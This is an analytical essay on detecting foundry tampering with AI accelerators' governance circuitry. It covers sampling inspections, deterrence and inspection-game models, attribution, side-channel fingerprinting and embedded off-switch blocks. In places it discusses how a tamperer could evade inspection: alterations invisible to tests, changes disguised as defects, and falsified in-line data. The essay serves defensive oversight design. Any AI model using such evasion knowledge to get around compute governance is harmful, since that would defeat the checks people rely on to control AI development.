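The foundry's government may worry that the inspectors' computers secretly copy the chip design, while the inspectors may worry that the government has rigged the computers to report a match. Arms-control researchers face the same difficulty with radiation detectors. Foreign equipment that has measured a warhead might contain secrets, so a country won't let it leave the building. The inspectors therefore can't examine the equipment afterwards.

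*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a way around this. The host presents several identical instruments, and the inspectors randomly choose one for the measurement and another to take home, where they can dismantle it at leisure. If the host rigged some of the instruments, the inspectors might take home a rigged one, and if it rigged all of them, they certainly would.

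The method can also protect the host. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) has the inspectors supply n copies of the equipment and lets the host take apart all but two. The parties then use the remaining two interchangeably. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) adopts the same rule. If one of ten copies is rigged and the host picks eight at random to take apart, it has an 80% chance of finding the rigged one. Advanced electron microscopes can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so supplying extra copies makes more sense for the computers that store and compare the images than for the microscopes.

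MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection doesn't solve every problem. It allows the examination to happen at a better place and time, but both instruments must remain unchanged after the selection, and inspectors must be able to confirm that they have. Small modules are easier to take home, but they are also harder to keep track of.

Practice has been more modest than these proposals. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination and kept it in its own storage between visits. Vavrek and colleagues propose recording how equipment responds to a secret series of random settings before the host receives it, then repeating the series afterwards. When they tested this on a gamma-ray detector, the method detected both kinds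 of tampering they tried. They still describe authenticating such equipment as an open problem.

### Keeping the design secret

Inspectors need the chip's layout, which is among the most valuable secrets in the industry and doesn't belong only to the company that designed the chip. Flashbots says that designers build layouts from a foundry's confidential kit of standard cells and manufacturing rules, and often license other parts of the chip from specialist firms. When Flashbots wrote, the most advanced process with an openly available kit was 130 nanometres. Projects such as OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, publish much of their logic but can still keep the layout closed. For a leading accelerator, the "open design" that Petrie and Aarne want is therefore realistic for the logic but much less so for the layout.

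Inspectors could compare chips with one another instead of with the layout, but this fails if the foundry has made the same change to all of them. The warhead researchers can use a randomly chosen warhead from a working missile as a genuine reference, because a country that relies on its missiles is unlikely to arm them with fakes. But finding an accelerator in use does not show that it is genuine, because one with weakened governance circuitry still works well for its owner.

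Another option is to hide the images from the inspectors and show them only the verdict. MacArthur and colleagues describe an information barrier around the measuring equipment that lets out only a red or green light. They concede that a barrier that protects the host's secrets also hides evidence from the inspectors, who may not be convinced by a few lights. The problem is worse for chips, because comparison software wrongly flags so many cells that someone has to look at the images.

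*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) goes further by having the host secretly load each detector with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. A matching warhead fills in the negative to give a uniform result, so the inspectors learn that it matches the genuine warhead but nothing else about either one. Chips are less suited to this method because dust and blemishes would leave a pattern even if the circuits were identical.

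The most practical option may be to let a few cleared specialists see everything. Flashbots suggests that a committee the foundry trusts with its layout and design kit could certify a set of reference images for others to use. It argues that one honest member would be enough. But the foundry would choose the members, a serious weakness when the foundry is the suspect. An agreement could instead let each side nominate some members and veto the other's nominees. Inspecting only the governance circuitry would also limit how much of the design they see, despite the blind spots.

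States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that host countries escorted inspectors and controlled their travel. Chip layouts, unlike those military secrets, belong to companies, which have good reason to fear leaks. In August 2025, Taiwan detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. According to nacicankaya, investigators found that the suspects had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from company screens. Flashbots expects foundries to object even to outsiders publishing images that match a layout, and thinks a designer who helped produce the images could lose access to the best processes.

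## Whether the penalty outweighs the gain

A good procedure gives inspectors some chance, P, of exposing a foundry or state that has altered chips. Whether this chance deters tampering depends on what the tamperer would gain by succeeding and lose by being caught. A 10% chance of detection is more than enough to stop some tamperers, while others would accept a 90% chance.

### The break-even point

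Let B be the gain from tampering that inspectors miss, and F the penalty for tampering that they find, both measured against staying honest. The tamperer wins B with probability 1 − P. With probability P it wins nothing and loses F. Its average result is

(1 − P)B − PF

Tampering loses on average if

P > B/(B + F)

The table shows the detection probability this requires for several penalties, and how many perfect inspections would provide it in the million-chip shipment.

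| Penalty | Detection probability needed | Inspections if 10,000 chips are altered | Inspections if 1,000 chips are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the gain | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 10 times the gain | 9.1% | 10 | 96 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 69 | 693 |
| A tenth of the gain | 90.9% | 239 | 2,394 |

Deterrence therefore requires less than a 95% chance of detection, unless the penalty is less than about a nineteenth of the gain. The 63% chance that Aarne and Petrie give for catching 1,000 altered chips would deter anyone whose penalty exceeds 58% of the gain.

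Deterrence depends on the tamperer's own estimate of P. If a foundry knows of a useful alteration that the microscopes can't show, it will put P near zero, and hardly any penalty will be large enough to deter it. With the visibility of 0.7 used earlier, P cannot exceed 70%, so the penalty has to be at least 43% of the gain.

### Gains that grow with the number of chips

If each altered chip is worth b to the tamperer, altering m chips is worth mb. Each extra chip then raises both the gain and the risk. With a sampling rate of p and a sensitivity of s, the penalty has to exceed

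mb(1 − sp)^m / [1 − (1 − sp)^m]

The penalty needed to outweigh the gain is largest when only one chip is altered (m = 1), at just under b/(sp). A penalty of b/(sp) is therefore enough for any number of altered chips, but a much smaller one would leave small-scale tampering profitable. If inspectors sample one chip in 1,000 and recognise every altered chip they open, the penalty has to be 1,000 times b. If they recognise only half, it has to be 2,000 times b.

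A smaller penalty is enough to deter a larger scheme because inspectors are more likely to catch it. At the same rate and with perfect sensitivity, the penalty must exceed 950b for 100 altered chips, 582b for 1,000 and 34b for 5,000. If b is the $30,000 assumed earlier as the price of an accelerator, a penalty of $30 million would be enough in every case.

The value of a forbidden project seldom rises in proportion to the number of chips. Suppose a project is worth nothing until the tamperer has enough altered chips, and $10 billion after that. If it needs 5,000 altered chips, 1,000 inspections are so likely to find one that a penalty of $68 million is enough to deter tampering. If it needs 1,000 altered chips, the same number of inspections requires a penalty of $5.8 billion. If it needs eight, the penalty has to be about $1.2 trillion, which nobody could collect.

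### Gains that survive discovery

The condition also assumes that a tamperer loses the whole gain when inspectors find an altered chip. But laboratories may take months to report, and the chips may be at work in the meantime. If the tamperer keeps a share r of the gain after discovery, the condition becomes

P > B/[(1 − r)B + F]

When the penalty equals the gain, letting a caught tamperer keep half the gain raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 50% to 67%. If 10,000 chips are altered, inspectors then need to check 110 chips instead of 69. When the penalty is ten times the gain, letting the tamperer keep all of the gain raises the required probability only from 9.1% to 10%.

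If F is less than rB, the required probability of discovery is above 100%. The tamperer still gains more than they lose when discovery is certain, so even inspecting every chip would not deter them.

The size of r depends on the project. If altered chips yield their value evenly over four years, and the laboratory work and any dispute over the results take one year, r is 25%. If the aim is to copy a powerful model out of a protected system, the tamperer could finish long before a laboratory reports its results, and r is 100%. Inspectors can lower r by holding the shipment until the results arrive. For extreme cases, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests demanding that the suspect turn off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. The report warns that such a pause could be very costly. It would also stop only the clusters that inspectors know about.

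### Catching more or punishing harder

This way of weighing crime against punishment comes from economics. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats the chance of catching offenders and the size of the punishment as things a government can choose. In Becker's model, offenders who are caught keep the proceeds but have the punishment subtracted from them, so they lose on average when P > B/F, which is the formula above with r = 1.

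A government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly, because threatening punishment costs less than police and courts. The same trade is possible with chip inspections. If 1,000 chips have been altered, cutting the sample from 1,000 chips to 100 lowers the chance of detection from 63% to 9.5% and saves $41 million to $130 million, at the earlier estimate of $46,000 to $145,000 per inspection. The penalty then has to rise from 0.58 to 9.5 times the gain from tampering to keep the tamperer at break-even.

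A harsher penalty can't always make up for a lower chance of detection. No court can take more than the offender has, and states will hesitate to sign an agreement under which one laboratory error could ruin them. Becker also showed that for people who like risk, a higher chance of punishment deters more than a proportionally harsher one. A government willing to risk its foreign relations for a lead in AI may well like risk, in which case a larger sample would deter it more than a harsher penalty.

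*Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury 2019) explains that Becker's theory implies an optimal amount of crime, since preventing the last few offences can cost more than the harm they do. Tolerating some offences is reasonable when a few hundred accelerators escape their licence checks, but it is much harder to accept when a single altered chip could leak a dangerous model.

### Why inspectors should announce their plan

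In Becker's model, an offender faces a fixed chance of capture, but inspectors and foundries respond to each other. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed how an arms inspector should allocate a limited number of inspections when the other side can choose when to cheat.

Suppose a foundry makes two shipments and the inspectors can check only one, but will catch any violation in the shipment they check. The inspectors score a point for catching a violation, the foundry scores a point for an undetected one, and neither scores if the foundry stays honest. The foundry could exploit any fixed choice by altering the other shipment, so the inspectors do best to check the first shipment one time in three and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The foundry still comes out a third of a point ahead on average, whether it alters the first shipment or waits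 and alters the second only if the inspection has been used.

In 1966, Michael Maschler modified the inspection game so that the inspector announces a random plan and commits to it. Suppose an inspection campaign that always catches tampering costs $100 million, and undetected tampering would do $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that the foundry's penalty if caught equals its gain if not, so it breaks even on tampering when the chance of inspection is 50%. If the two sides choose at the same time, neither can settle on a fixed choice, because inspectors who expect honesty would save their money and a foundry that expects no inspection would tamper. In equilibrium, the inspectors run the campaign half the time and the foundry tampers 10% of the time, which costs the inspectors an average of $100 million in inspections and damage. If the inspectors instead commit publicly to a chance slightly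 above 50%, the foundry does better by never tampering, and the inspectors' average cost falls to about $50 million.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leadership" for an inspector's commitment to a random schedule, and argues that it applies naturally to inspections. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) found that under such a commitment, the inspected party behaves legally as long as inspections remain. That condition matters for a foundry inspectorate with a fixed annual budget, because a foundry that learns in October that the money has run out has no reason to stay honest until January.

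Inspectors should publish the sampling rate but not which chips they will draw. They also have to resist cutting the rate later to save money, because a successful deterrent produces years of clean results and a finance ministry will ask what the inspections are for. Drawing the sample in public would reveal a cut, since anyone could count the selected chips. Funding the inspections several years ahead would also help.

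### Cheats who fear exposure

Cryptographers reached a similar condition while designing protocols that let several parties compute something together without revealing their private data. Protecting against every possible cheat takes a lot of computation, so in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell considered parties who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. They thought this described many businesses, politicians and diplomats.

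Some cryptographic protocols guarantee that the honest parties will notice an attempt to cheat with at least a set probability, called the "deterrence factor". In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives a factor of one half. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the factor is nine tenths. Opening nine out of ten is practical for copies of data but not for accelerators.

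Aumann and Lindell define the factor as the chance of detection when somebody cheats. The chance across all runs would not work, because it could be at most 1% for a party that cheats one time in a hundred. P in the deterrence condition is likewise the chance of detection when tampering occurs, so a foundry that tampers with one shipment in ten still faces the full P on that shipment.

In *Calling out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi worked out how large the factor has to be. If a party's payoff is Uₕ for honesty, U_c for successful cheating and U_f for failed cheating, the factor must exceed (U_c − Uₕ)/(U_c − U_f). Setting these payoffs to 0, B and −F gives B/(B + F) again.

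### A game about hidden circuits and fines

*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of reasoning to chip manufacturing. A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit that stays inactive until certain conditions trigger it. In the paper's example, a manufacturer inserts one of four types of trojan, which cause damage worth 1, 2, 4 and 12 units. The buyer can test for only two types at a time. If the inserted type is one of those two, the manufacturer pays a fine. Otherwise the buyer suffers the damage and the manufacturer gains the same amount.

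Both sides choose at random because either would lose by being predictable. With a fine of 8, the manufacturer's best strategy is to use the most damaging trojan 16% of the time and the least damaging 32% of the time, because the buyer tests hardest for the most damaging one. The buyer then comes out ahead by 2.19 units on average. The two sides break even at a fine of about 3.05.

Under the condition derived above, the buyer has to test for a trojan with probability V/(V + F) to make it unprofitable, where V is the damage and F is the fine. At the break-even fine of 3.05, that means testing for the four types about 25%, 40%, 57% and 80% of the time. These figures add up to roughly 200%, the most a buyer can achieve by testing for two types at a time. With a smaller fine, the total would be higher, and at least one type would always be profitable. For accelerators, the equivalent of a type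 of trojan is a kind of alteration that needs its own inspection method, so inspectors with few methods need larger penalties.

Saad and colleagues also tried a version in which people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. When both sides did this to the same moderate degree, the buyer concentrated on the worst trojans, the manufacturer moved to milder ones, and the buyer's advantage fell by 30% to 1.54. The break-even fine rose to about 4.

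The model assumes that testing for the right type of trojan always succeeds, and the results depend heavily on this. If the right test worked only half the time, the break-even fine in the same example would be 12, about four times as high, because even constant testing would catch the worst trojan only half the time. The model also assumes that the manufacturer must insert a trojan. A manufacturer that could decline would do so at any fine above the break-even level, which is the outcome inspectors want. Saad and colleagues chose the damage values for illustration because no data existed. The fines therefore show how the parts of the problem are related, but not what a real fine should be.

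### What a foundry stands to lose

Saad and colleagues count cancelled contracts and lost reputation, as well as money, as part of the fine. In principle, a foundry has a great deal of business and reputation to lose. TSMC's revenue was about $122 billion in 2025. In 2024 it was about $90 billion, of which 22% came from one customer that TSMC's accounts don't name (generally taken to be Apple) and 12% from another (probably Nvidia).

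A foundry acting for money should be easy to deter. Suppose somebody pays a foundry of this size $150 million, the full price of 5,000 accelerators, to alter that many. If discovery would cost the foundry a year's revenue, the break-even detection probability is 0.12%, and destructively inspecting one of the million chips gives a 0.5% chance of detection. If discovery would cost only 1% of a year's revenue, the break-even probability is 11%, and 24 inspections are enough.

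But customers may not be able to impose that loss. TSMC makes so many of the world's most advanced chips that all the other manufacturers together could not take over its orders. A customer that left would also have to adapt its designs to another company's process. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington policy institute CSIS, puts the cost of designing a leading AI GPU at more than $500 million for a 5-nanometre process and possibly over $700 million for 3 nanometres. It also says that major changes to design and manufacturing usually take two to three years. Adapting an existing design should cost less than starting again, but a chip company that left abruptly would have little to sell in the meantime. TSMC could offer the freed capacity to that company's competitors, who already want more than they can get.

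Customers could still move later generations of chips elsewhere, demand lower prices or sue. These penalties arrive slowly, and a manager who expects to retire in three years may ignore them. Some evidence also suggests that buyers tolerate a lot. CSIS mentions an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, and TSMC's revenue then grew by about a third in 2025. But this is weak evidence about tampering, because nobody accused TSMC of altering its other customers' chips.

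The penalty also depends on who receives the altered chips. If the foundry sabotages a customer's accelerators, that customer has a strong reason to punish it. If it weakens governance circuitry for its own government, the other customers still receive good chips and may see the matter as a dispute between states. Other governments would then have to punish the foundry, through fines or by cutting off the machines and spare parts it needs. A cutoff could do enormous damage to the foundry, but it would also reduce the chip supply of the countries imposing it.

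### What a state stands to lose

A state that orders its foundry to tamper with chips can claim that a few engineers acted alone, arrest them and promise reforms. Suppose the penalty would be ten times the gain if others held the state responsible, but the state expects them to do so only one time in ten when tampering is detected. The expected penalty upon detection then equals the gain, and the detection probability needed to deter the state rises from 9.1% to 50%.

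The gain may also be of a different kind. Aarne and Petrie include a simple model of two powers that have agreed to restrain AI development. Each can comply or secretly break the rules, and once one side notices a violation, both drop the restraints and race. They set the value of continued compliance at 1, and the value of losing the race or of a catastrophe at 0. Breaking the agreement is a bad bet if

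W × (1 − D) × Q < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, D the chance that racing ends in catastrophe for both sides, and Q the violator's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With W = 1.5 and D = 10%, a state should comply unless it puts its chance of winning above 74%. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

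The model accounts for detection through Q, because slow detection gives the violator a longer lead. To see what the model implies for sampling, suppose that D is still 10% and that a state whose altered chips go unnoticed always wins the race unless there is a catastrophe. If inspectors find the chips, the race begins at once, either on even terms or with the violator ahead.

| Value of winning (compliance = 1) | Detection needed if the race is then even | Detection needed if the violator then has a 60% chance of winning |
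|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 22% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 65% |
| 2 | 89% | No sample deters |
| 2.5 | No sample deters | No sample deters |

If the scheme needs 1,000 altered chips, a 52% chance of detection requires 731 perfect inspections, and an 89% chance requires about 2,200. Sampling one chip in a thousand gives a 63% chance of detection, which would deter tampering in both cases in the first row. In the second row, it would be enough if the race is then even but would fall just short if the violator is ahead. In the cases where no sample deters tampering, the state prefers an open race to the agreement and might leave the agreement without tampering.

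Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their results are sensitive to W, the value of winning. They consider 1.5 a reasonable compromise between states that want to expand without limit and states that mostly want to keep what they have. Nobody can measure how much a government values winning, and its view may change with an election or a breakthrough. A higher chance of catastrophe, D, favours compliance. At W = 1.5, a state that puts D above one third would comply even if it were sure of winning a race in which no catastrophe occurred.

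Rules that chips enforce automatically may be less stable than rules that chips only help to verify. A state that gets around the enforcement can ignore the rules while chips still restrict its rivals. Stronger governance circuitry therefore increases a state's reward for weakening the circuitry in its own chips.

### What suspicion costs without proof

Past cases suggest that an accusation can be expensive whether or not it is true. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro's share price fell by about 40% in a day. The company hired an investigations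 firm, which found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and added to it in 2021, but nobody has shown the public an altered board.

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the regulator is not known to have published any technical evidence of a backdoor. Chinese officials then discouraged domestic companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. Suspicion was only one cause, since Washington had blocked the sales for part of the year and Beijing wanted its companies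 to buy Chinese chips.

The two cases show that markets and governments can impose large penalties quickly, which helps deterrence. But they acted before there was proof, so an honest company could be penalized too. The H20 case also shows that governance circuitry can arouse suspicion, since location tracking and remote shutdown are among the functions an agreement might require.

False alarms do not necessarily make tampering more attractive. If an honest foundry and a tamperer are equally likely to be falsely accused, false alarms add the same expected penalty for both, so inspectors still need a B/(B + F) chance of finding real tampering. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, analysed inspections that can raise false alarms and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies when the inspector announces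 its procedure in advance.

False alarms make taking part more expensive for an honest foundry. With a penalty of $10 billion and a 5% chance of a false accusation, it can expect to lose $500 million per shipment, several times what the inspections cost. It would want either a much lower error rate or a smaller penalty. But if negotiators cut the penalty from ten times the gain from tampering to an amount equal to the gain, inspectors need a 50% chance of detection to deter tampering, instead of 9.1%.

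### Proving who did it

An altered chip shows that something changed between the design and the laboratory, but not who was responsible. The foundry's management could have ordered the change, or an insider could have made it for a foreign government that wanted to discredit the foundry. The packaging plant or the company that prepared the masks might be to blame instead. Each can blame the others, and a state behind any of them can wait for the dispute to fade.

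The fault may also be accidental. A flaw in a mask can print the same fault on every chip, and a faulty programming machine can write a wrong setting into thousands of them. If the fault disables a licence check, it looks like sabotage. Suppose one shipment in 100 contains 1,000 deliberately altered chips, which inspectors have a 63% chance of finding, and 5% of honest shipments contain an innocent defect that looks the same. When inspectors find such a fault, there is then only an 11% chance that it is sabotage. If investigators can rule out enough innocent defects that only 0.1% of honest shipments still look suspicious, the chance rises to 86%.

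Production records and sister chips from the same wafer help inspectors tell tampering from accidental defects. It also helps to ask whether the fault would be useful to an attacker, since random damage seldom disables one protective function and leaves the rest of the chip working perfectly. But a careful tamperer would try to make the change look like an ordinary defect, and a state would prefer a change it could plausibly call a mistake.

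Evidence that convinces only the inspectors deters less than evidence that convinces everyone. Asharov and Orlandi describe a citizen who catches a powerful company cheating but can't prove it to a judge, so only the citizen thinks less of the company. They add a certificate of cheating that anyone can check, and require that nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. They also ensure that publishing it doesn't reveal the honest party's secrets. Because public exposure hurts the cheat more, a lower chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

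Chip inspectors would need equivalent evidence that could convince neutral governments without publishing the chip's layout. Signed images, joint custody and a second laboratory would partly meet this need. But Asharov and Orlandi's protocol relies on a signature that only the cheat could have made, and a photograph of a circuit has no such link to the circuit's maker. Part of the case would therefore always rest on the custody records and on trust in the witnesses.

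### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Even with good proof of tampering, the other states must still decide whether to punish it after it has happened. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the punishment for a violation is that both sides start racing. With W = 1.5, a 10% chance of catastrophe and even odds, racing is worth 0.675 to the side that was cheated. If that side could disable the altered chips and return to the agreement, it would get close to 1. It would therefore rather forgive the violation than carry out the threat, so the threat does little to deter a tamperer who foresees this.

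If the tamperer expects others to impose the penalty only with probability c, the condition becomes P > B/(B + cF). Doubling the penalty therefore adds no deterrence if it also halves c. When the penalty is ten times the gain, reducing c from 1 to 0.2 raises the required detection probability from 9.1% to 33%, and reducing c to 0.05 raises it to 67%.

Smaller penalties are often more believable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses to ambiguous findings in rough order of severity, beginning with a request for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control. A focused investigation might follow, with a higher sampling rate for the suspect facility, and then more intrusive checks. The enforcing states could also apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability, so that nobody can commit a serious violation through a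 series of ambiguous ones without penalty. Some of these measures would affect a foundry immediately. Raising the sampling rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100 would destroy another 9,000 chips from the next million, worth $270 million, and a rule could make the foundry pay for them.

A deposit would remove much of the doubt about enforcement. The state or foundry would pay the penalty in advance to a neutral institution and get it back, with interest, if no tampering was found for a set number of years. Collecting the penalty would no longer depend on political will, but someone would still have to rule that tampering had occurred. A large state could afford to deposit the $5.8 billion that would deter a $10 billion project needing 1,000 altered chips, but no state could post a large enough deposit for a project that needs only eight.

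## Making a small sample say more about the chips that remain

To catch a project that needs only eight altered chips without destroying much more of the shipment, inspectors have to learn something from each inspection about the chips they leave intact.

Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors can learn more about the remaining chips from a small sample, because nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical. There is also no known way to image all of one of the remaining chips without destroying it.

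Random sampling answers part of this objection. If inspectors draw 1,000 of the million chips at random, inspect them perfectly and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3,000 of the others are altered, even if no two chips are identical. But 3,000 altered chips could still do a lot of harm, and lowering that limit to 100 would take 29,512 clean inspections. Engineers have suggested cheaper checks that could cover the surviving chips, and designs that would make an altered chip easier to recognise.

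### Destroyed chips as a reference

Before taking a chip apart, inspectors can run a fixed set of calculations on it and record how much power it uses, how long signals take to cross it or what radio waves it emits. If the laboratory then finds no tampering, inspectors can use these measurements as a baseline. They can run the same calculations on every remaining chip and look more closely at any whose measurements differ.

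Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues introduced this method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). They argued that repeating a measurement averages out the instruments' noise, according to *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), lecture slides from the University of New Mexico. The remaining difficulty is telling an alteration from the accidental differences between unaltered chips. The researchers simulated the power use of encryption circuits with random manufacturing variation of up to 7.5%, and their statistical tests could find alterations 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit.

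That is impressive for a small circuit but not for an accelerator. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a change 10,000 times smaller than the chip would still involve 8 million transistors. Weakening a licence check would probably take far fewer. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller changes, even in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors, would require engineers to design chips differently.

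In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), Jin and Makris measured timing instead of power. A small alteration barely affects a whole chip's power use, but it can noticeably slow one signal. They simulated 990 unaltered copies of a small encryption circuit, again with variation of up to 7.5%, and recorded 10,432 delays in each. They then simulated 800 altered copies. In 600 of these, the alteration was about the size of four logic gates and changed a signal passing through it, and the method detected all of them. In the other 200, the alteration was six times larger but read a signal without changing it, and the method detected 36%.

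All 990 sound copies went into the reference, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would flag a sound chip by mistake. Real chips may also vary in ways the simulation left out. Renauld, Standaert and colleagues observe in *A Formal Study of Power Variability Issues and Side-Channel Attacks* that making two chips that behave the same gets harder as features shrink. They wrote this when 65-nanometre chips were about to become common in security devices, and accelerators are now many generations past that.

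Some later experiments used real chips. UNM describes one from 2010 on 45 chips made with a 65-nanometre process. Test circuits imitated an alteration by drawing a tiny extra current at one of nine places, and the researchers measured the steady current at four points on the chip. Correcting for each chip's electrical resistance let them detect more alterations. But the correction relied on special circuits built into the chip, which a dishonest foundry would also make.

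A method described in 2016 averages the delays of many chips and compares the result with a simulation. Averaging cancels out random differences between chips but preserves any change they all share. The method works best when the foundry has altered the whole shipment, but then taking one chip apart would be enough anyway. If only one chip in a thousand is altered, averaging the whole shipment shrinks the effect a thousandfold. Inspectors could average each lot separately, but lots differ from one another even without tampering.

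Even an unreliable test could help a great deal, because inspectors would use it only to choose which chips to open. Suppose 1,000 of the million chips are altered, the test wrongly flags 1% of sound chips, and inspectors draw their whole sample from the flagged ones. The table shows how many they need to inspect.

| Share of altered chips the test flags | Inspections needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|
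| 36% | 86 |
| 5% | about 600 |
| 1.5% | about 2,000 |
| 1%, the same as for sound chips | about 2,990 |

If the test flagged 36% of altered chips, the lower of Jin and Makris's two results, it would cut the sample from 2,990 chips to 86. Nobody has shown that a test on a current accelerator would do that well, but one that flagged 5% of altered chips would still cut the sample by four fifths. Testing a million chips for five minutes each would take 100 test stations about 35 days. The inspectors would have to run the stations themselves, because a foundry could report false results.

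The foundry might also choose an alteration that the test can't detect. A circuit that does nothing until someone triggers it may hardly affect power or timing, and a stolen copy of a chip's secret key doesn't affect them at all. If altered chips looked more typical than sound ones, drawing only from the flagged chips would be worse than drawing at random. Inspectors should therefore keep part of the sample random.

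The reference is also reliable only if the laboratory judged the destroyed chips correctly. If the foundry has made the same change to every chip and the laboratory's method can't detect it, the altered chips become the standard, so every other altered chip matches it and a sound chip would look suspicious.

### Measurements from the production line

Between production steps, a foundry measures the width of the printed lines on its wafers, the thickness of each new film and how well each layer lines up with the one below, because catching an error early avoids weeks of wasted processing. These "in-line" measurements might also reveal that someone has printed a wafer from a different mask or changed how the plant processes it.

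In January 2026, IBM's Effendi Leobandung described a way to detect malicious tampering using in-line data, without destroying any chips. He spoke at *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), a NIST-hosted session where engineers from Google and Microsoft argued that cloud providers have to verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone.

NIST's summary of the session contains no detection rates, so the main argument for the idea is coverage. The million-chip shipment comes from 25,000 wafers, and a sample of 1,000 chips can include chips from at most 4% of those wafers. In-line measurements could cover every wafer, including the few that a selective tamperer had altered. They would also be available months before a laboratory could report on the finished chips. They would not reveal tampering with the keys and settings written into the chips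 later.

A foundry could use its own measurements to catch a dishonest employee, provided the employee can't edit them. But if the foundry itself is the suspect, it can invent normal measurements for the altered wafers. The signed records that SEMI recommends would not prevent this, because the foundry could sign the false measurements.

Inspectors could check for false data by measuring the same features on the chips they destroy. This would help when the laboratory can't recognise the alteration itself but can recognise an unexpected line width. If the inspection were perfect, the comparison would add nothing. A foundry would need to falsify the data only for the altered wafers, so inspectors would find a mismatch only if they drew a chip from one of those wafers, and inspecting that chip would reveal the tampering anyway.

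To learn about the other wafers, inspectors would need measurements that the foundry doesn't control. They could install their own sealed instrument in the plant and pick wafers at random between steps. Measuring a wafer doesn't destroy it, so they could check many more than they could take apart. If the foundry altered 1,000 chips by changing 25 wafers, inspectors who measured one wafer in ten would have a 93% chance of measuring at least one changed wafer. The instrument would still have to be able to detect the alteration, and inspectors would have to measure the wafer at a step when the alteration was detectable.

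Foundries would resist mutual monitoring of advanced chip production for fear of leaking trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect their home governments to regard a leak as an economic and even a military threat. Harack and colleagues think such monitoring may be politically impossible unless there is a way to do it without revealing those secrets. With such a method, states could build verification circuits into the fastest chips and trust them.

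### Thousands of small off-switches

Inspectors would also learn more from each chip if tampering had to leave more traces. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across every accelerator, with each block checking for a licence on its own.

When the chip is switched on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number with a secret key, and the block checks the signature against a matching public key fixed in its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one. Each block also performs a small but essential task, such as part of an addition or steering data left or right, and stops when its allowance reaches zero. The chip is designed to need regular approval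 because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden, shielded chip.

Petrie estimates that checking signatures in the proposed design would take about 9,000 logic gates, and a whole block fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the number in an H100. These figures have not been measured on a working chip.

Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more finished chips. Such a project would have to make thousands of precise changes to each chip without damaging it. A foundry could make the changes more easily by putting them in the mask set, since every chip printed from it would carry them. The blocks would therefore add relatively little to a foundry's costs, but could make its tampering much easier to find.

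Petrie says in one place that an attacker would have to change "every single" block, and in another that they would have to change the majority. If every block must be altered, an inspector needs to image only one. If half are enough, imaging ten randomly chosen blocks gives a 99.9% chance of including an altered one. At the speed assumed earlier, imaging one layer of an accelerator takes 19 days, but imaging the 10,000 blocks would take a little over two hours, not counting the time to move between them. The inspector would still have to strip the chip layer by layer.

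Dust would matter much less too. Even if an inspector had only a 1% chance of noticing the change in any one block, imaging 500 altered blocks would give a 99.3% chance of noticing it in at least one, if the misses were independent. An inspection that would otherwise recognise only half of the altered chips it examined would then recognise nearly all of them. With 1,000 altered chips and 1,000 inspections, this would raise the detection probability from 39% to 63%. Imaging more blocks could not raise it further, because that would not change how many altered chips the sample contains.

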